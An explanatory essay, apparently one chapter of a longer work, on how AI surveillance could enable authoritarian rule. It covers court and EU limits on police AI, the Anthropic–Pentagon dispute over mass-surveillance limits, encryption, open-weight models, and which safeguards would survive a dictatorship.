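In *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance*, Tokson (2025) argues that courts should use the Fourth Amendment to prevent authoritarian rule as well as to protect privacy. Judges usually ask whether a particular search was reasonable, but Tokson wants them to assume that police will use an AI system everywhere and aggressively, and to restrict it before they do.

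He would have judges supervise camera networks without always requiring a full warrant. Police could search stored footage after someone reported a crime, but only for places or people with an obvious connection to it. Courts or legislatures could limit these searches to serious crimes and prohibit the use of the software to report crimes automatically.

That last rule matters because of petty offences. If cameras catch everyone who speeds or jaywalks, police have legal grounds to arrest almost anybody, and they could single out people who criticise the mayor.

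Tokson also wants strict rules for police robots. A robot is property, so it should never use deadly force to defend itself. When a civilian is in danger, a human operator should usually decide whether to use deadly force. He would limit robots' use of lesser force and their power to search people and homes. Local civilian boards could decide which crimes AI systems may police.

These rules would make it harder to build an automated police force by accident, but they depend on officials who obey judges. Tokson's example shows that much can also depend on soldiers. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to take over parliament. Staff and legislators barricaded the doors, and the soldiers did not fire. Parliament voted within hours to end martial law, and the constitutional court later removed Yoon from office. If Yoon had sent machines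 that followed his orders, parliament might not have been able to vote.

### Europe's exceptions

The European Union's AI Act contains a more specific restriction. Since February 2025, it has banned police from using live face recognition in public places, with three exceptions:

- searching for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack
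- finding suspects in certain serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

A country must pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, the police can start first but must request approval within 24 hours. The Act also bans companies and governments from building face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras.

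The rules are weaker for searching recorded footage, as the security services in Belarus did. Police have to connect the search to a crime and get approval within 48 hours, but they don't need approval to make a first identification of a suspect. These rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027. The Act does not cover systems that governments use only for defence or national security.

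Hungary tested the AI Act almost immediately. In March 2025, its parliament passed a law allowing bans on Pride marches and the use of face recognition to identify people who attended anyway, even though attending was only a minor offence. Critics argued that the law broke the Act. The Budapest march went ahead in June with at least 100,000 people by most estimates, and the police later said they would not punish participants. The size of the crowd seems to have protected them more than the Act did.

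### A company that refused

In 2026, the US Defense Department excluded Anthropic from its supply chain after the company refused to drop two limits on the use of its Claude models, including a ban on mass surveillance of Americans. The dispute tests whether an AI company can act as a check on a government.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) includes emails and memos from both Anthropic and the Department of War. The department had used a special version of Claude since March 2025, under terms that allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn, the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Secretary Pete Hegseth's memorandum for the Department of War (2026) made this a general policy in January,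 giving officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract.

Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) pointed out that the government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI could combine these records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He argued that where such surveillance is legal, it is only because the law hasn't caught up with AI.

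The department replied in a court filing that it had "no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans (which is illegal)", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Amodei, told reporters that the country's surveillance laws had already gone through the democratic process (Breaking Defense, 2026). On this view, elected officials decide how much surveillance to allow, and a contractor shouldn't add its own rules.

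The department and Anthropic could both be right if they mean different things by surveillance. An agency that considers buying data lawful can honestly say that it does no illegal surveillance while using AI to analyse bought records of millions of people. This explains why a promise to obey the law didn't satisfy Anthropic, though it doesn't show that the department planned to do such analysis.

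On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

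OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department the same day. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) quotes the main terms, which allow use for "all lawful purposes". The first version restricted only the monitoring of "private information", which left room for the use of data bought from brokers, as SiliconANGLE (2026) noted. After widespread criticism, the two sides added a clause on 2 March that forbids deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through purchased data. The Intercept (2026) found OpenAI's explanations muddled. The clause does not cover unintentional surveillance, and the National Security Agency could still sign a separate agreement.

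But OpenAI may be better able than Anthropic to notice a violation, because it runs the models on its own cloud, with software that looks for forbidden uses. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude, and its limit on surveillance was only a promise in a contract.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued under two different laws and got opposite results. In August, the California court set aside the wider ban and one of the two supply chain designations. Michael had described Anthropic as a hostile company that might tamper with its software during a war, but the day after Hegseth signed the designation, he had emailed Amodei about a possible contract, saying "I think we are very close here." The judge found that Anthropic had no access to its models once the department was running them, and that the government had been punishing the company for public criticism.

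In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority ruled that the department had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's opinions (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

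The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the law was meant for saboteurs. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, an industry group that backed Anthropic in court, quotes her warning that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk if it is willing and able to enforce limits that the department finds unreasonable. If that reading stands, a company that can detect and stop forbidden surveillance is in more legal danger than one that can only complain about it.

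On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in November. Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree to do so, since it has overturned similar rulings for the government in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

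Whatever the outcome, these cases won't settle how much surveillance may be done with AI. The California judge said early on that her court should not decide this question, and the Cato Institute (2026) agrees that it belongs to Congress.

The department has a good argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that an army can't plan properly if a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of a product the army depends on. Voters also can't remove the head of an AI company, so a society that relied on Amodei to restrain its army would have replaced one unaccountable power with another.

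Anthropic's refusal did not keep advanced AI from the department, because a competitor was available within hours. But the refusal started a public argument, which probably helped get OpenAI's contract to address purchased data. Anthropic's technology also gave it some bargaining power. By April, according to news reports that the California court cites, the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's newer Mythos model.

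Competition between AI companies helps citizens in some ways and the government in others. Suppose there are five companies, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of giving in when the government asks it to watch people or to censor its chatbot. The chance that at least one agrees to watch people is over 99.9 per cent, and the government may need only one. The chance that at least one refuses to censor is 67 per cent, and people could switch to that company unless the government blocked it. If the government publicly punishes the first company to refuse, the others become more likely to give in, which makes surveillance more likely and an uncensored chatbot less likely.

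### What Amodei wants from lawmakers

In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed laws that would make such limits depend less on companies. Congress would stop agencies from buying data in bulk to analyse Americans and ban fully autonomous weapons inside the country, including for the police. Weapons for use abroad would have to respond to courts, legislation and senior officers. A court might hold an off switch, or developers might train the weapons to recognise legitimate authority.

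His most unusual proposal is that anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government should have access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them. A small business fighting a fine, for example, would not have to rely on a free chatbot against a government AI that is far better at law. This would help people who get a hearing, but not critics whom the police watch in secret, because they have no case to argue.

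Amodei also wants checks on AI companies. He would require outside testing of the most capable models and let the government block dangerous ones. That power could give the government another way to punish a company that refuses an order, so he would limit it to four risks, including biological weapons and loss of control over AI, and add protections against political favouritism. The dispute over Claude suggests these protections would need to be strong.

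Abroad, he wants democracies to share chips with each other and deny them to adversaries. Countries could join this coalition only if they rejected AI-powered repression and adopted similar safeguards at home.

### What encryption protects

People can also protect some of what they say without waiting for a law. End-to-end encryption, which Signal and WhatsApp use, prevents the company that carries a message from reading it. In simplified form, it works like this:

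1. Each phone creates two linked numbers, a public key that it shares and a private key that it keeps.
2. Each phone combines its own private key with the other phone's public key. Both arrive at the same secret number, which nobody who has seen only the public keys can feasibly work out.
3. The sender's phone uses the secret to scramble the message, and the recipient's phone uses it to unscramble the message. The company's computers handle only the scrambled version.

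Encrypting data takes very little computation, but breaking the encryption can take an enormous amount. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. A billion computers each trying a trillion values a second would need about 11 billion years to try them all.

The earlier estimate that AI could read a whole country's words for $200,000 a day assumed that the government already had them. If most private messages are encrypted, the government has to get into phones or make companies change their apps. Encryption therefore restores part of the limit on surveillance that AI had removed.

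But encryption doesn't hide metadata, such as who contacted whom, when and from where. If the nurse and her thirty colleagues used an encrypted chat, the app's records might show that 31 people at one hospital began exchanging hundreds of messages the day after their wages failed to arrive, and the police could see this without reading any of the messages. Some apps, such as Signal, keep very little of this information, but a phone company can still see that a customer is using one. In Xinjiang, the police app flagged the use of WhatsApp itself as suspicious.

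Encryption also can't protect a message on the phone that displays it. Spyware such as Pegasus, from the Israeli company NSO Group, can copy messages from an infected phone, and an officer at a checkpoint can demand that someone unlock theirs. An AI assistant that summarises someone's chats may send them to the company that runs it. Large groups are especially exposed. If each of the 31 people has a 2 per cent chance of informing or losing control of their phone, the police have a 47 per cent chance of getting the whole chat.

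AI could also weaken encryption. If a model found a mathematical weakness in a widely used method, an attacker might no longer have to try every possible key. Whoever had the strongest AI might find the weakness first, and a government that found it could keep it secret.

Signal and Apple's iMessage already combine older encryption methods with a newer one designed to resist quantum computers, which should help if only one of them fails. But nobody can add new protection to old messages that a government has already copied.

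### Ordinary people with AI

Citizens can use AI to watch their government. More than 370 journalists spent about a year on the Panama Papers, a 2016 leak of 11.5 million files about hidden offshore wealth. If the files averaged 1,000 words, a model that costs $0.10 per million tokens could read them all for about $1,500. Journalists would still have to check what it found, but a small newspaper could now attempt an investigation that used to need an international team.

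Citizens can also use face recognition to identify agents of the state. During the 2020 protests in Belarus, the artist Andrew Maximov published a video in which software appeared to identify masked riot police from the visible parts of their faces. An officer who expects his neighbours to learn his name may hesitate before beating someone. The Belarusian state has since used the same kind of software on far more people, because it has the footage and passport photographs to identify them and the prisons to hold them.

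AI makes leaked files easier to read, but journalists still need someone to leak them. A government that uses AI to monitor its officials could make leaks rarer.

Open-weight models make it harder for a government to cut off access to AI. A nurse who runs one on her own computer could ask about unpaid wages without sending her question to a company or leaving a record on anyone else's machine. No company can switch the model off, even under government orders. This would be useful in a country where a few censored chatbots answer most questions. However, a laptop can run only fairly small models, and the largest open ones need hardware that few people can afford.

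Open models are useful to autocrats for the same reasons. The tool for watching Chinese critics abroad relied on an open model. A poor autocracy that could never train a good model can download one, train it not to refuse requests, and keep it indefinitely.

Whether an open AI model helps citizens or the government more probably depends on what citizens could use before. In a democracy, they already have good commercial chatbots, so an open model adds less. Under a government that blocks those chatbots, an open model could add a great deal, but the secret police would probably have more computers to run it on.

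### Does defence favour the individual?

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues that societies should deliberately develop technologies that make defence easier than attack. He calls this approach "d/acc", where the d can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. His examples include encryption, more secure software, and Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add corrections to posts. A note appears only if people who usually disagree find it helpful, so no single authority decides what is true. Provenance records could also serve this purpose if no government controlled the list of trusted signers.

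Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta was releasing open models, made a related case for them in a 2024 letter. He argued that they would keep power from concentrating in a few companies, and that if everyone had similar AI, large institutions could use their greater computing power to restrain smaller malicious actors. The second argument is much less reassuring when the malicious actor is the government.

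Amodei objects that people can defend themselves against powerful AI only with AI of comparable strength. In his June essay, he compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War, and an individual with a laptop would presumably be at an even greater disadvantage.

Who is right depends on the threat. Ordinary encryption protects someone with an old phone from a government with a million computers, as long as the mathematics holds. Software security is less favourable to the person with the phone. Suppose the phone has 100 flaws. Volunteers with open models find and fix the easiest 95, while a government with far more computing power finds the easiest 99. The government still has four ways in and needs only one. The volunteers' one advantage is that each repair protects everyone who installs it. If they fixed the same 99 flaws, the government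 would have none left to use.

The government's advantage is greatest in physical force. A better chatbot won't protect a crowd from armed drones, and few people would be safer if every citizen owned armed drones too.

Giving everyone the same model also doesn't give them equal power, because computing power is concentrated. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing them. A government with a large datacentre can run a million copies of a model while a citizen runs one. That advantage matters a lot for searching every phone in the country for security flaws, though hardly at all for answering a question about employment law.

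The same concentration makes it possible to deny chips to a dictator, as Amodei wants. It also means his plan puts a great deal of power in the hands of a few democracies and companies, and they would then have to restrain themselves. His company's dispute with the Pentagon is a reason to doubt that such restraint will be easy.

Buterin accepts that decentralisation may not be enough. In a 2025 follow-up, he suggested that the world might need a way to cut available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two if AI became too dangerous. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless several international bodies approved their continued use each week. To prevent favouritism, the bodies would have to approve all the chips or none. Even so, this plan to protect a decentralised world would depend on an extremely powerful central switch.

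### What would still work under a dictatorship

The order in which a ruler takes control matters, because some protections disappear as soon as he controls the courts, while others can survive that.

| Check | Before a takeover | Under an established regime |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on how police use data | Strong if judges are independent and officials obey | Almost useless |
| Limits on what anyone collects | Strong | The new ruler starts with fewer records |
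| A company's refusal | Weak, but can start a public argument | Almost useless for domestic companies |
| Competing chatbots | Useful to citizens, and also to the government | Useful if people can reach foreign ones |
| Encryption | Protects the content of messages | Still works, but using it may attract the police |
| Open-weight models | Mostly a backup | Useful to people who have a copy and a computer, and to the regime |
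| AI for journalists | Strong if they can publish | Mostly limited to exiles who receive leaks |
| Chip controls | Depend on the countries that make chips | Can still slow a foreign regime |

Technology that works without permission is therefore the most durable protection, though a regime can make it very inconvenient. Iranians have smuggled in satellite internet terminals, which their government has banned and tried to jam. Such tools help people communicate and get evidence out of the country, but they didn't stop the killings in January.

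Laws can't constrain a ruler who ignores them, but earlier laws can still affect how much he knows. Before the Second World War, the Netherlands built an unusually complete population register, which included people's religion. After Germany invaded in 1940, the occupiers used it to find Jews. The Nazis murdered about three quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands, compared with about a quarter in France. Historians cite the register as one of several reasons for the difference.

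This is a weakness in rules that let police store everything but restrict when they may search it. Tokson's plan for searching footage after a crime, for example, requires someone to keep the footage. Closing the data broker loophole would stop agencies from buying people's records, but the brokers would still have them, and a new government could seize them. If police and companies had to delete such records after 30 days, a new ruler would inherit only one month of records of everyone's movements, and he couldn't use them to imprison people for joining a march years earlier.
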